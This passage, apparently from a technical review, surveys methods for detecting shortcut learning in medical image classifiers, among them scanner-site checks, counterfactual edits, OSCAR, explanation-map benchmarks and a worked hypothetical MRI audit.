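A simple check is to calculate the AUROC within each site, where knowing the site doesn't help. In the example, it is 0.76 within each site and 0.76 overall, so the site contributed nothing. If the overall AUROC were clearly higher than the AUROCs within sites, the site, or something linked to it such as more severe disease at one hospital, would be helping the classifier.

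Removing site effects can also introduce errors. *Harmonization for Parkinson's Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification* warns that it can involve circular reasoning. For example, a correction that uses diagnoses to preserve disease information must not use the test participants' diagnoses, because their features could then encode the diagnoses the classifier is supposed to predict.

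A small change after a signal is removed is weaker evidence against reliance on it than a large change is for reliance. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data in which the label was strongly linked to sex. The networks performed worse on people who did not fit this link, yet removing the direction that encoded sex did not affect classification performance. A network may spread the same signal over several directions, so the auditor should check that a new probe can't detect it after the removal.

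### Comparing the classifier's weights with a scanner probe

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) proposes a test that needs no generative model. It trains a linear probe to recognise the scanner from the classifier's features, then compares the probe's weights v with the weights w that the classifier gives to a class:

cos = (w·v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means both use the same direction in feature space, and 0 means the directions are at right angles. The method projects both sets of weights onto the directions in which the features vary most before comparing them.

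The first test used a network that recognises four standard views in fetal ultrasound images. A probe identified the scanner with an AUROC of 0.914, but its weights were nearly at right angles to the classifier's. The researchers then selected training images so that most images of each view came from a single scanner (for example, 700 of 1,000 thigh bone images). The two sets of weights became more aligned, especially in a network trained to predict both the view and the scanner.

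They also examined a network that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. Its classifier was moderately aligned with the probe for cervical length, a recognised risk factor, and only weakly aligned with the probe for the scanner. It was strongly aligned with the probe for birth weight, but the researchers disregarded this result because that probe was too inaccurate (AUROC 0.61) for its weights to mean much.

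Low alignment does not rule out shortcut learning as the cause when a network does badly on a new scanner, although *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* concludes that it does. Suppose changing the scanner shifts one feature by 1 and another by 10, while the classifier uses only the first. If both features have the same random variation, the probe will rely mostly on the second, and the cosine will be only 0.10. But if the disease also shifts the first feature by 1, the scanner changes the score as much as the disease does.

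### Adding or removing a cue with a diffusion model

Editing the image tests the whole network rather than its last layer. Diffusion models made such edits practical for cues that are hard to paint over, such as a pacemaker. These models learn to remove random noise from images, and can therefore redraw part of an image realistically. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, remove a cue in three steps:

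1. They add noise to the image until it hides the details but not the overall structure.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise step by step. At each step, a separate classifier that recognises pacemakers pushes the image towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps it close to the original.
3. In the second half of the process, the method restores every area that differs little from the original, which keeps the edit local.

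Pushing in the other direction adds a pacemaker. The auditor then runs both versions through the classifier being tested and subtracts one probability from the other.

To check the method, Weng and colleagues trained networks on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the cue. At 50%, the cue did not help predict the label. The table shows how the edits changed the average probability of the condition.

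| Condition and cue | Positive cases with cue | Cue removed | Cue added | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | −0.40 | +0.26 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | −0.14 | +0.03 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | −0.04 | +0.22 | 0.13 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | −0.15 | +0.20 | 0.19 |
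| | 50% | +0.04 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

The average signed change distinguishes the networks better than the average absolute change. The pacemaker edits changed the balanced network's probabilities by an average of 0.12, but the increases and decreases cancelled out. This suggests that edits have side effects that differ from image to image. Testing in both directions also matters, because removing drains lowered the probability of a collapsed lung by only 0.04, and an auditor who never added a drain would have missed most of the reliance.

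The main risk is that the generator changes signs of disease along with the cue. If most of its training images with pacemakers show enlarged hearts, it may also shrink the heart when it removes a pacemaker. Weng and colleagues reduce this risk by training the pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease and by restricting the edited area, although restricting the area would not work for scanner noise.

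Later generators can make changes that affect the whole image. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion that can turn an image into noise and reverse the process. The model receives the patient's age and sex, the direction of the X-ray, and whether there is fluid around the lungs. It converts the image to noise using the true values, then regenerates the image with one value changed.

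Researchers trained ten sets of classifiers to detect fluid, strengthening the link between fluid and X-ray direction in the training images from one set to the next. At the strongest level, fluid was present in 81% of back-to-front images and 0.6% of front-to-back images. Flipping the direction changed 11% of predictions at the weakest level and 47% at the strongest. There was no similar rise in the share of predictions changed by harmless edits, such as small shifts in position. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 because the test images contained the same link as the training images.

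Even at the weakest level, fluid was more common in back-to-front images (18%) than in the others (10%), so the 11% may include some reliance, as well as side effects of the edits. In a separate test of the generator, 99.6% of flipped images passed for the other direction, but a fluid classifier's output matched the original label in only 73% of them. That classifier makes errors, so the edits did not necessarily change the fluid in the rest. Side effects could not easily explain the rise to 47%, however, since all the classifiers were tested on edits from the same generator.

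In a second experiment, Xing and colleagues added flipped images to the training data. With the strongest link, this cut the share of changed predictions from 59% to 12%, while the AUROC on real images stayed almost the same. They used one generator for training and another for the audit, so a network could not pass the audit just by learning to ignore the first generator's peculiarities.

### Comparing maps across a dataset with OSCAR

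A pattern too faint to notice on one map may be visible across a thousand. OSCAR, the method of Achara and colleagues, compares three networks. T is the network under audit, S predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex, and B is trained for the same task as T, but on data in which the attribute and the label are almost unrelated.

OSCAR computes a map for every test image, averages the values within each region, and ranks the regions. The median rank of each region across all images gives one ranking per network. If T relies on sex, its ranking should resemble that of S more than the shared anatomy would lead us to expect. OSCAR measures this with a partial correlation. It subtracts from the rankings of T and S what a linear regression on B's ranking predicts, then correlates what is left. This is equivalent to

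ρ = (r_TS − r_TB r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

where r_TS is the correlation between the rankings of T and S, and so on. For example, if r_TS = 0.7, r_TB = 0.5 and r_SB = 0.4, then ρ is 0.63. With r_TS = 0.2, it would be 0, because the balanced network would account for all the similarity. Each region's contribution to ρ produces a map of where the shortcut may lie.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on face photographs, chest X-rays and brain MRI, using datasets with a strong artificial link between the label and sex or gender. For example, 4,975 of 5,000 X-rays of women showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 25 of 5,000 X-rays of men. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for MRI, where the network detected Alzheimer's disease. As the researchers weakened the link, the values for X-rays fell towards zero and those for faces became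 negative.

A probe would not have revealed this difference. In one type of X-ray network, the probe predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.924 when the training data contained the strong link and 0.909 when the data were balanced.

These experiments did not test OSCAR on scanner effects, and using it for them would need some care. A scanner trace that affects every region equally would not raise one region above another in the rankings. Two networks can also rank the same region highly for different reasons, for example if the hippocampus both shrinks in Alzheimer's disease and looks different on each scanner. The main experiments used Grad-CAM with its final ReLU, so evidence against the class had no effect on the rankings. The method tests significance by shuffling the regions at random, which probably makes the correlations look more certain than they are, because neighbouring regions tend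 to have similar ranks.

### When preprocessing supplies the cue

Preparing images for analysis can add a shortcut. Before analysing brain MRI scans, researchers often use software to remove the skull from the images, a step called skull-stripping. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of network on scans with and without this step, using 990 scans of patients and 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex. Average accuracy was 71% without skull-stripping and 82% with it.

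Tinauer and colleagues then turned the scans into pure black and white, which removes the texture of the brain but preserves its shape. On skull-stripped scans, accuracy was still between 78% and 82%, depending on the brightness threshold. Relevance propagation maps highlighted the outline of the brain that skull-stripping had created. The researchers conclude that the networks used this outline as a shortcut.

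The evidence that the networks used shape is stronger than the evidence that this was a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline can contain a real sign of disease. One black-and-white version of the unstripped scans also reached 78%, so part of the gain is possible without skull-stripping. The maps used a setting that shows only positive relevance, so they could not reveal an outline that counted as evidence against the disease. A more direct test would be to skull-strip the same scan with several programs, because any change in the score would come from the software rather than the patient.

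### The same tissue on six scanners

With tissue samples, auditors can compare real scans instead of generated ones. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, at the company Lunit, scanned 323 lung cancer samples on six machines. They tested five foundation models, large pretrained networks that turn tissue images into features for other classifiers. For each one, they trained a classifier to predict whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, then measured how much its logit varied between scans of the same sample:

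variation = standard deviation across scanners / |average across scanners|

The table shows the average over the samples. ScanGen is an extra training objective that moves the features of the same sample scanned on different scanners closer together and moves the features of different samples from the same scanner apart.

| Foundation model | Variation | Variation with ScanGen | AUROC | AUROC with ScanGen |
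|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.121 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.318 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.206 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Gigapath | 0.450 | 0.414 | 0.736 | 0.770 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.821 | 0.835 |

The scanner affected all five models. In two-dimensional plots of the features, UNI was the only model whose images did not cluster by scanner, but its predictions varied across scanners about as much as the other models' did.

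The measure depends strongly on the size of the logit. Logits of 2.0 and 2.4 give a variation of 0.09, while −0.1 and 0.3 give 2.0, although both pairs differ by 0.4. The second pair does matter more for the diagnosis, because it crosses the boundary between the classes. The measure also has no sign, so it can't show whether one scanner consistently favours the mutation. It therefore establishes that the classifiers are sensitive to scanners, but not that they learned a link between scanner and mutation.

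### X-ray machines and chest drains in MedCLIP

MedCLIP is a network trained to match chest X-rays with medical text. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 linear probes to its image encoder at different depths and trained each to detect a disease. They measured confidence at each depth as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. Earlier work with artificial shortcuts had found that noise spread over the whole image raises confidence in early layers, while a small object raises it in later ones.

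For collapsed lungs, confidence in images with and without drains diverged in the later layers, as expected for an object as small as a drain. But confidence also rose late in ill patients without drains, as it would if the later layers recognised the disease itself. In a second dataset, with two makes of X-ray machine, confidence in the diagnosis of a collapsed lung jumped in the early layers, which would fit a diffuse signal from the machine. However, only 0.4% of patients in that dataset had a collapsed lung, so a probe that gave everyone a probability of 0.004 would have a confidence of almost 0.5 without using any shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues add that images from one machine contain a letter "R" in the corner, and that three of five images they checked had a drain despite the label "no drain".

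The AUROCs are more informative. They were similar for images with drains (0.840) and without (0.812). For a collapsed lung, the AUROC was 0.801 on the Philips machine and 0.852 on the other, but 0.875 for all images together, which suggests that information about the machine helps the probe rank patients. Given the number of patients in each group, the final probe must rank an ill patient from the Philips machine above a healthy patient from the other one with a probability of at least 0.94.

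This would make sense as a shortcut, because collapsed lungs were almost eight times as common in the Philips training images. But the Philips patients may also have been sicker in other ways. The test set contained only 82 ill patients, so the AUROCs are uncertain. Only four of those patients came from the other machine, too few for the reverse comparison. For an enlarged heart, which was about equally common on both machines, the overall AUROC of 0.905 lay between the values for the two machines, 0.893 and 0.917.

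### An audit for a two-scanner MRI model

The following audit combines methods from this section and earlier ones. It is not a published protocol, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a network detects a brain disease from MRI. In both its training and test data, 80% of the people scanned on scanner A were ill, compared with 20% on scanner B.

1. **Fix the question.** The auditor chooses the logit for the disease as the score, because probabilities near 0 or 1 can hide a scanner effect. Repeat scans of the same person on the same machine usually differ by less than 0.3, so this becomes the threshold for an effect. A learned shortcut should make scanner A raise the score, and the auditor writes this prediction down before looking at any results.

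2. **Compare performance within and across scanners.** The AUROC is 0.87 overall but 0.80 on each scanner. As in the test of cases with and against the link, the auditor also compares ill people on A with healthy people on B, which gives 0.92, and ill people on B with healthy people on A, which gives 0.61. Either the scanner or a difference between the patients is helping the network.

3. **Split the score with signs.** The auditor computes integrated gradients for healthy people on scanner A, using scans of several healthy people from scanner B as baselines. On average, the support comes to +1.1 and the opposition to −0.3. No region contributes more than 0.03, so the maps look empty, but the total is +0.8. Healthy people on scanner B average about zero against the same baselines.

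4. **Check the residuals.** The auditor divides the variance of the score as in ICON's brain MRI audits. Diagnosis receives 39%, the scanner 6%, and 55% remains unexplained. The scanner's share is small partly because diagnosis receives the credit for the variance they share. In a subset with equal numbers of ill and healthy people on each scanner, it rises to about 11%. The auditor then tests whether the unexplained share is related to anything missing from the list, such as software updates or errors in skull-stripping. To separate out the ignored part, the auditor measures how much of the difference between the scanners' features lies along the last layer's weights.

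5. **Change the scanner.** Twenty people have a scan on each machine. Scanner A raises the score by an average of 0.7, and does so in 18 of the 20. This is more than repeat scans can explain, and the direction matches the prediction. If such pairs were unavailable, the auditor could use a generator, after checking that its edits leave the signs of disease alone. DECAF could add information about how the network reacts to incomplete scans.

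6. **Separate a learned shortcut from a general disturbance.** The auditor trains a second network on data with equal proportions of ill people on both scanners and repeats the previous step. The average difference falls to 0.1, so the first network had learned most of its reaction from the link between scanner and disease.

A shift of 0.7 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.67, enough to change a borderline diagnosis. If a new hospital had the same two scanners but the disease were equally common among patients scanned on each, we would expect an AUROC of about 0.78 instead of 0.87.

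If the paired scans had shown no difference in step 5, the gap in step 2 would probably have come from differences between the patients, for example because scanner A is in a hospital that treats more severe cases. If the second network had still reacted by 0.6 in step 6, balancing the training data would not have been enough, and the developers would have had to make the scans more alike or train the network to give the same score to both scans of a person.

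## How well explanation maps reveal shortcuts that were planted

To measure how often explanation maps miss a shortcut, researchers plant an artificial cue in the training images, check that the network uses it, and see whether the maps highlight it. Audits of real hospital models cannot measure this because the auditor never learns for certain what the model relied on.

### Three cues in chest X-rays

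Early evidence was mixed. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2020 that many explanation methods could detect a spurious background in photographs of birds and dogs, but in 2022 they found gradient-based methods ineffective on X-rays of hands and knees. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, then ran a larger comparison on chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart and added one of three cues to between 0% and 100% of the images of ill patients:

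- a hospital tag in the lower left corner
- bright vertical lines, which foreign material in the X-ray machine can cause
- a slanted edge that hides part of the bottom of the image

The test images contained the cue as often as the training images did. The AUROC therefore rose as the cue became more common, and almost reached 1 when every ill patient's image had it.

The researchers applied five explanation methods to a trained ResNet-50: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, a method that generates altered images, LIME and SHAP. LIME and SHAP both hide patches of the image and record how the network's output changes. LIME then fits a simple linear model to the results, while SHAP uses them to estimate Shapley values. The researchers also tested Attri-Net, a classifier with a built-in explanation. Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue's pixels that fall within the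 top 10% of the explanation map. They calculated it only for images in which the cue changed the predicted class.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was very good at finding the tag, which is small enough to fit into its patches, but did poorly with the lines. Only Attri-Net made the lines recognisable. Guided backpropagation gave similar results whether or not the training images contained the cue.

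Sun and colleagues consider this a failure because they expect a sensitivity of zero for a network trained without the cue. But they measured only images in which the cue changed the network's answer. The cue therefore influenced the score, and a correct map should highlight it.

The measure also favours small cues. If a cue covers a fifth of the image, at most half of its pixels can be in the top 10%, and if scanner noise covers the whole image, at most a tenth can be. All three cues appeared only in ill patients, so they were evidence for an enlarged heart, and discarding opposing evidence could do little to lower a map's score.

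### What Attri-Net gains and gives up

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, describe a fuller version of the model. For each finding, such as an enlarged heart, Attri-Net classifies an X-ray in three steps:

1. A generator network produces a map of changes that would make the X-ray look like one without the finding. During training, a second network tries to tell the changed X-rays from real ones without the finding, which forces the changes to be realistic.
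2. The model averages the map over blocks of 32 × 32 pixels. This reduces an image of 320 × 320 pixels to 100 numbers.
3. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The sum is the score for the finding.

The classifier's only information about the X-ray comes from the map, so the products account exactly for the last step. They can be positive or negative, but the explanation shown to users keeps only the positive ones. If the positive products sum to 3.0 and the negative ones to −2.5, the user sees the 3.0 but not the −2.5 that lowers the score to 0.5.

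Attri-Net classifies about as well as ResNet-50, an ordinary network. Its AUROC was 0.873 on one collection of chest X-rays, where ResNet-50 scored 0.875, and it scored slightly higher than ResNet-50 on two others. Specialised models did better on some collections, scoring up to 0.930 on the first.

Attri-Net's maps are much more specific to a finding than other methods' maps. In grids of four X-rays, of which only one showed the finding, 68% to 95% of its attribution fell on the correct X-ray. The best other method reached 32% to 69%, depending on the collection. But only 8% to 21% of Attri-Net's attribution fell inside the areas experts had marked as diseased, which was no better than SHAP overall.

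The researchers added guidance, a training objective that penalises attribution outside marked areas. The share of attribution inside the diseased areas rose to between 16% and 40%, while the AUROC fell by up to 0.025. They suggest that the unguided model reached its higher accuracy by using irrelevant features.

Attri-Net also learns an average map for all patients with a finding, which can expose a shortcut without anyone looking through individual images. The researchers planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the X-rays with an enlarged heart. The text was readable in the average map, and 74.7% of its pixels were among the map's top 10%. It also appeared faintly in the map for fluid in the lungs, probably because the two conditions often occur together. This was a favourable test because the text was always in the same place, and a ruler that moves from image to image would blur in the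 average.

Guidance towards the centre of the image reduced the 74.7% to 0.2%, but the text may still have influenced the diagnosis. The generator receives the whole X-ray, so the text could cause it to draw larger changes around the heart. Removing the text and checking whether the score changes would test this, but the researchers measured only the map.

### Better-looking maps without better behaviour

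In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this kind of guidance changes what a network relies on. They pasted images of ten types of clothing onto small photographs and planted one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. In the strongest version, the cue matched the type of clothing in 95% of the training images.

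To measure reliance without any map, they showed the networks images that contained only the clothing and images that contained only the cue:

preference = accuracy with clothing only − accuracy with cue only

For example, a network that correctly classifies 60% of the clothing-only images and 90% of the cue-only images has a preference of −30 points, so it relies mainly on the shortcut.

Two ways of using clothing outlines during training were compared. One changes the images, for example by also training on images of the clothing alone. The other changes the explanation map, by penalising attribution outside the clothing or matching the map to the outline.

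Changing the images improved accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average when the cue no longer matched the label. Training on the clothing alone was most effective and most reliably moved the networks' preference towards the clothing. It helped most with the coloured square and with backgrounds strongly linked to the label. It helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the clothing and so remains after the background is removed.

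Changing the map raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The maps improved most for gradient-based methods, which resemble the method used in training, and less for methods that hide parts of the image. An auditor who saw the attribution move from the square to the clothing could therefore overestimate how much the network had improved.

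The reverse also happened when the background matched the label in 95% of images. Training on the clothing alone improved both accuracy and preference, but all six explanation methods became worse at identifying the pixels that affected the output. A map can be faithful because it highlights the shortcut a bad network uses, so the map's faithfulness and the network's behaviour need separate tests.

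The benchmark uses small, artificial images. The researchers also chose the strength of each objective by its accuracy on test images with a random cue, which makes the results optimistic. A hospital that has only images with the shortcut could not choose the strength this way.

### Hiding the region that should matter

Another test hides the medically relevant region and measures how well the network still performs. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 93,203 chest X-rays that were either complete, had the lungs hidden, or had everything except the lungs hidden. Networks trained and tested with a rectangle covering the lungs still reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60.

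Networks trained on complete images did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone. A radiology resident who examined a sample of the images without lungs found only 2 of 35 cases of disease.

Some of what remained was medically relevant. For example, the heart lies largely outside the lung outline, and fluid can be visible at the outline's edge. But the networks trained on images without lungs reached AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.63 on X-rays from another collection, so much of what they had learned was specific to the original data.

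SHAP maps highlighted both the heart and pacemakers as evidence for an enlarged heart. A pacemaker does not enlarge the heart, so this is a shortcut that an auditor could recognise and look for. In images without lungs, the maps highlighted the edges for no apparent reason. Sourget and colleagues warn that SHAP may miss global shortcuts such as scanner noise because it explains one image at a time. Hiding one patch of an image also leaves the same noise visible in the rest of it.

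Even a map that highlights the right place can mislead. The researchers tested networks that detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye. Doctors recognise glaucoma partly by the proportions of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. SHAP highlighted the disc, and networks did poorly without it. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in glaucoma images only, a network trained on the disc alone separated those images perfectly from healthy ones. It was reacting to the size of the visible area, although disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

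### Maps against trivial controls

A map can also look convincing even if it contains no information about the network. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors that distinguish real photographs in product reviews from AI-made ones. It compares explanations of these detectors with three trivial controls: a random map, a blob in the centre, and the edges in the picture.

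These detectors had learned a real shortcut, the file format: the real photographs were WebP files and the AI-made images were JPEG files. One detector reached a PR-AUC of 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.09. The score fell to 0.7254 when the researchers converted the AI-made test images to WebP.

The first attempted fix was to convert only the AI-made images before training. The new detector missed about three quarters of the AI-made images in their original format because it had learned to recognise the conversion itself. With the same detector design, applying the same final conversion to both classes raised the PR-AUC on original files from 0.680 to 0.892.

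To test the maps, the researchers blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the score for "AI-made" fell. On the detector from the first fix, no map beat the random one. That detector classified 96 of 100 photographs with AI edits as real, so its score hardly changed whatever was blurred. On the improved detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random map for edited photographs and 8 did for fully generated images. The centre and edge maps, which were among the 17, never beat it, and neither did any version of Grad-CAM.

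A map's success therefore depended on the detector as well as the method. It also depended on the test. On the first detector, filling the regions with the average colour instead of blurring them changed whether one family of methods did better or worse than the random map.

Overlap with the edited area was a poor substitute for this test. Many edits were near the middle of the photograph, so the centre map scored 0.462 for overlap, almost as high as the best explanation's 0.466. The edge map's highest point fell inside the edit in 65% of photographs, a higher rate than for any explanation that worked on all the photographs.

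The maps played no part in finding the format shortcut. Kuturin and colleagues found it by changing the format and watching the score.

### Finding and correcting shortcuts with little data

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested on five image tasks whether explanations can help correct a network as well as expose a shortcut. In the balanced versions of four tasks, the cue matched the class in 98% of 1,000 images, leaving only 10 exceptions in each class. The fifth task used images of ovarian follicles, whose size is naturally linked to their stage of growth.

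The researchers used SpRAy, which groups images with similar attribution maps, to find the exceptions. If a network recognises some images by a watermark and others by a smile, the maps should form two groups. Correction methods can then use these groups as labels for the cue.

One such method, RR-ClArC, computes a concept activation vector for the cue and trains the network to react less to it. Another, CFKD, needs no cue labels. It makes small edits to each image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher decides whether the true class has changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue.

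| Task | Cue | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true cue labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Strength of a watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 74.5% | no usable labels | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's staining colour | 55.3% | 81.3% | no usable labels | 78.7% |
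| Follicle growth | Follicle size | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

SpRAy's labels were almost perfect for background brightness but poor for the watermark. It marked 30 non-smiling faces as having a strong watermark, but only 6 did. For hair colour, it often grouped the pictures by background colour instead of gender, and for tissue, it detected a black bar in some images from one hospital. The background colour and the black bar may be shortcuts that nobody planted.

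Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers identified the groups by eye after trying many different settings. They knew what they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't would find the same groups.

CFKD gave the best average accuracy in six of nine comparisons. However, a network trained on balanced data stood in for a human expert as its teacher, and Bender had helped develop the method. In a version of the tissue task with an uneven cue, CFKD did not improve average accuracy, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Only two examples of each exception were available for choosing settings, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

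### Local and spread-out cues

| Cue | Extent | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital tag | Small, fixed place | SHAP and Attri-Net |
| Bright lines | Long and thin | Attri-Net |
| Watermark strength | Small, varies gradually | SpRAy, with many errors |
| Background brightness | Most of the image | SpRAy |
| Staining colour | Whole image | SpRAy, only in part |
| File format | Whole image, hard to see | Converting the files |

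A small cue in a fixed place is the easiest to see in a single map. SpRAy, however, did better with background brightness than with a small watermark, because it looks for consistent differences between groups of maps, so the cue does not have to stand out in any one of them. OSCAR, the method from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, has a similar advantage.

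An explanation map also cannot show a cue that is missing from the image it explains, like the red square that Bacha and George planted.

Concept-based methods depend less on location. DDxBasis exposed the randomly placed green dot and ICON exposed the microscope lens, but in both cases the researchers had put the cue on the list of possible concept names. None of these experiments planted an invisible trace, such as scanner noise, and tested whether an ordinary explanation map revealed it.

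### Magnitude or both signs

Many evaluations discard the sign of a map, which can make an irrelevant cue look important. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one set of networks on data in which 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, a second on data in which half of each did, and a third on photographs without it. Only the first set could use the watermark as a shortcut, and its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

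The researchers then computed maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and relevance propagation, and took their absolute values. All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three sets of networks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while the training data explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter that uses no network. A second experiment, which changed the lightness of the whole image, supported the same conclusion.

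The maps may be partly right for the networks that had never seen a watermark, because an unfamiliar object can affect the score. The networks trained with equal numbers of watermarks are a clearer test. Their AUROC was about 0.89 however the watermarks were arranged, so the watermark hardly affected how they ranked the images, but their maps still highlighted it.

Taking absolute values could explain some of this. Suppose 100 pixels of the watermark each add 0.02 to the score and another 100 each subtract 0.02. The magnitudes add up to 4, but the net effect is 0. Signed totals over the watermark might distinguish the networks that used the shortcut from those that did not. Clark and colleagues removed the signs before measuring importance, so their results do not show whether this works.

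Keeping the sign would not solve every problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes suppressors, features that are unrelated to the label but help a model remove noise from other features. Suppose one feature measures lesion texture plus scanner brightness, and another measures scanner brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the texture. A signed map would mark the second feature as opposing evidence, although the network uses it to cancel out the brightness in the first. Changing the brightness would reveal this, because both features would change equally and the score would stay the same.

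*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal, which adjusts maps to give suppressors less importance. It reduced false attributions on a benchmark with known answers. This helps to find features related to the label, but an auditor who wants to know everything that moves the score still needs to see the suppressors.

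Negative values in an explanation map can reveal a shortcut that positive values alone would miss. In Delzer and Bender's smiling task, a strong watermark usually accompanied a smile. For one person who was not smiling, the map for "not smiling" was positive on the mouth and negative on the watermark. A map of positive values alone would have shown only the mouth and suggested that the network was working correctly.

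This is a single picture, and none of these studies measured how much the sign helps. A test would need a planted cue that lowers the score, like the coloured patches in the skin archive, and three versions of the same map, one with both signs, one with absolute values and one with only positive values. The tests of DECAF on reversed effects come closest, but they did not examine whether a map could reveal an unknown cue.

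The residuals have had even less testing on planted shortcuts. Researchers could test the ignored part on the networks trained with equal numbers of watermarks, since a good method should assign the watermark little or no net effect on their scores. To test the unexplained share, they could repeat the experiment with the microscope lens but leave the lens off ICON's list. If the share rose as the network relied more on the lens, it could help reveal shortcuts that nobody had thought to name. For the vanishing response, they could plant a cue that affects only partly revealed images and check whether high fragility predicts errors on poor or incomplete scans.
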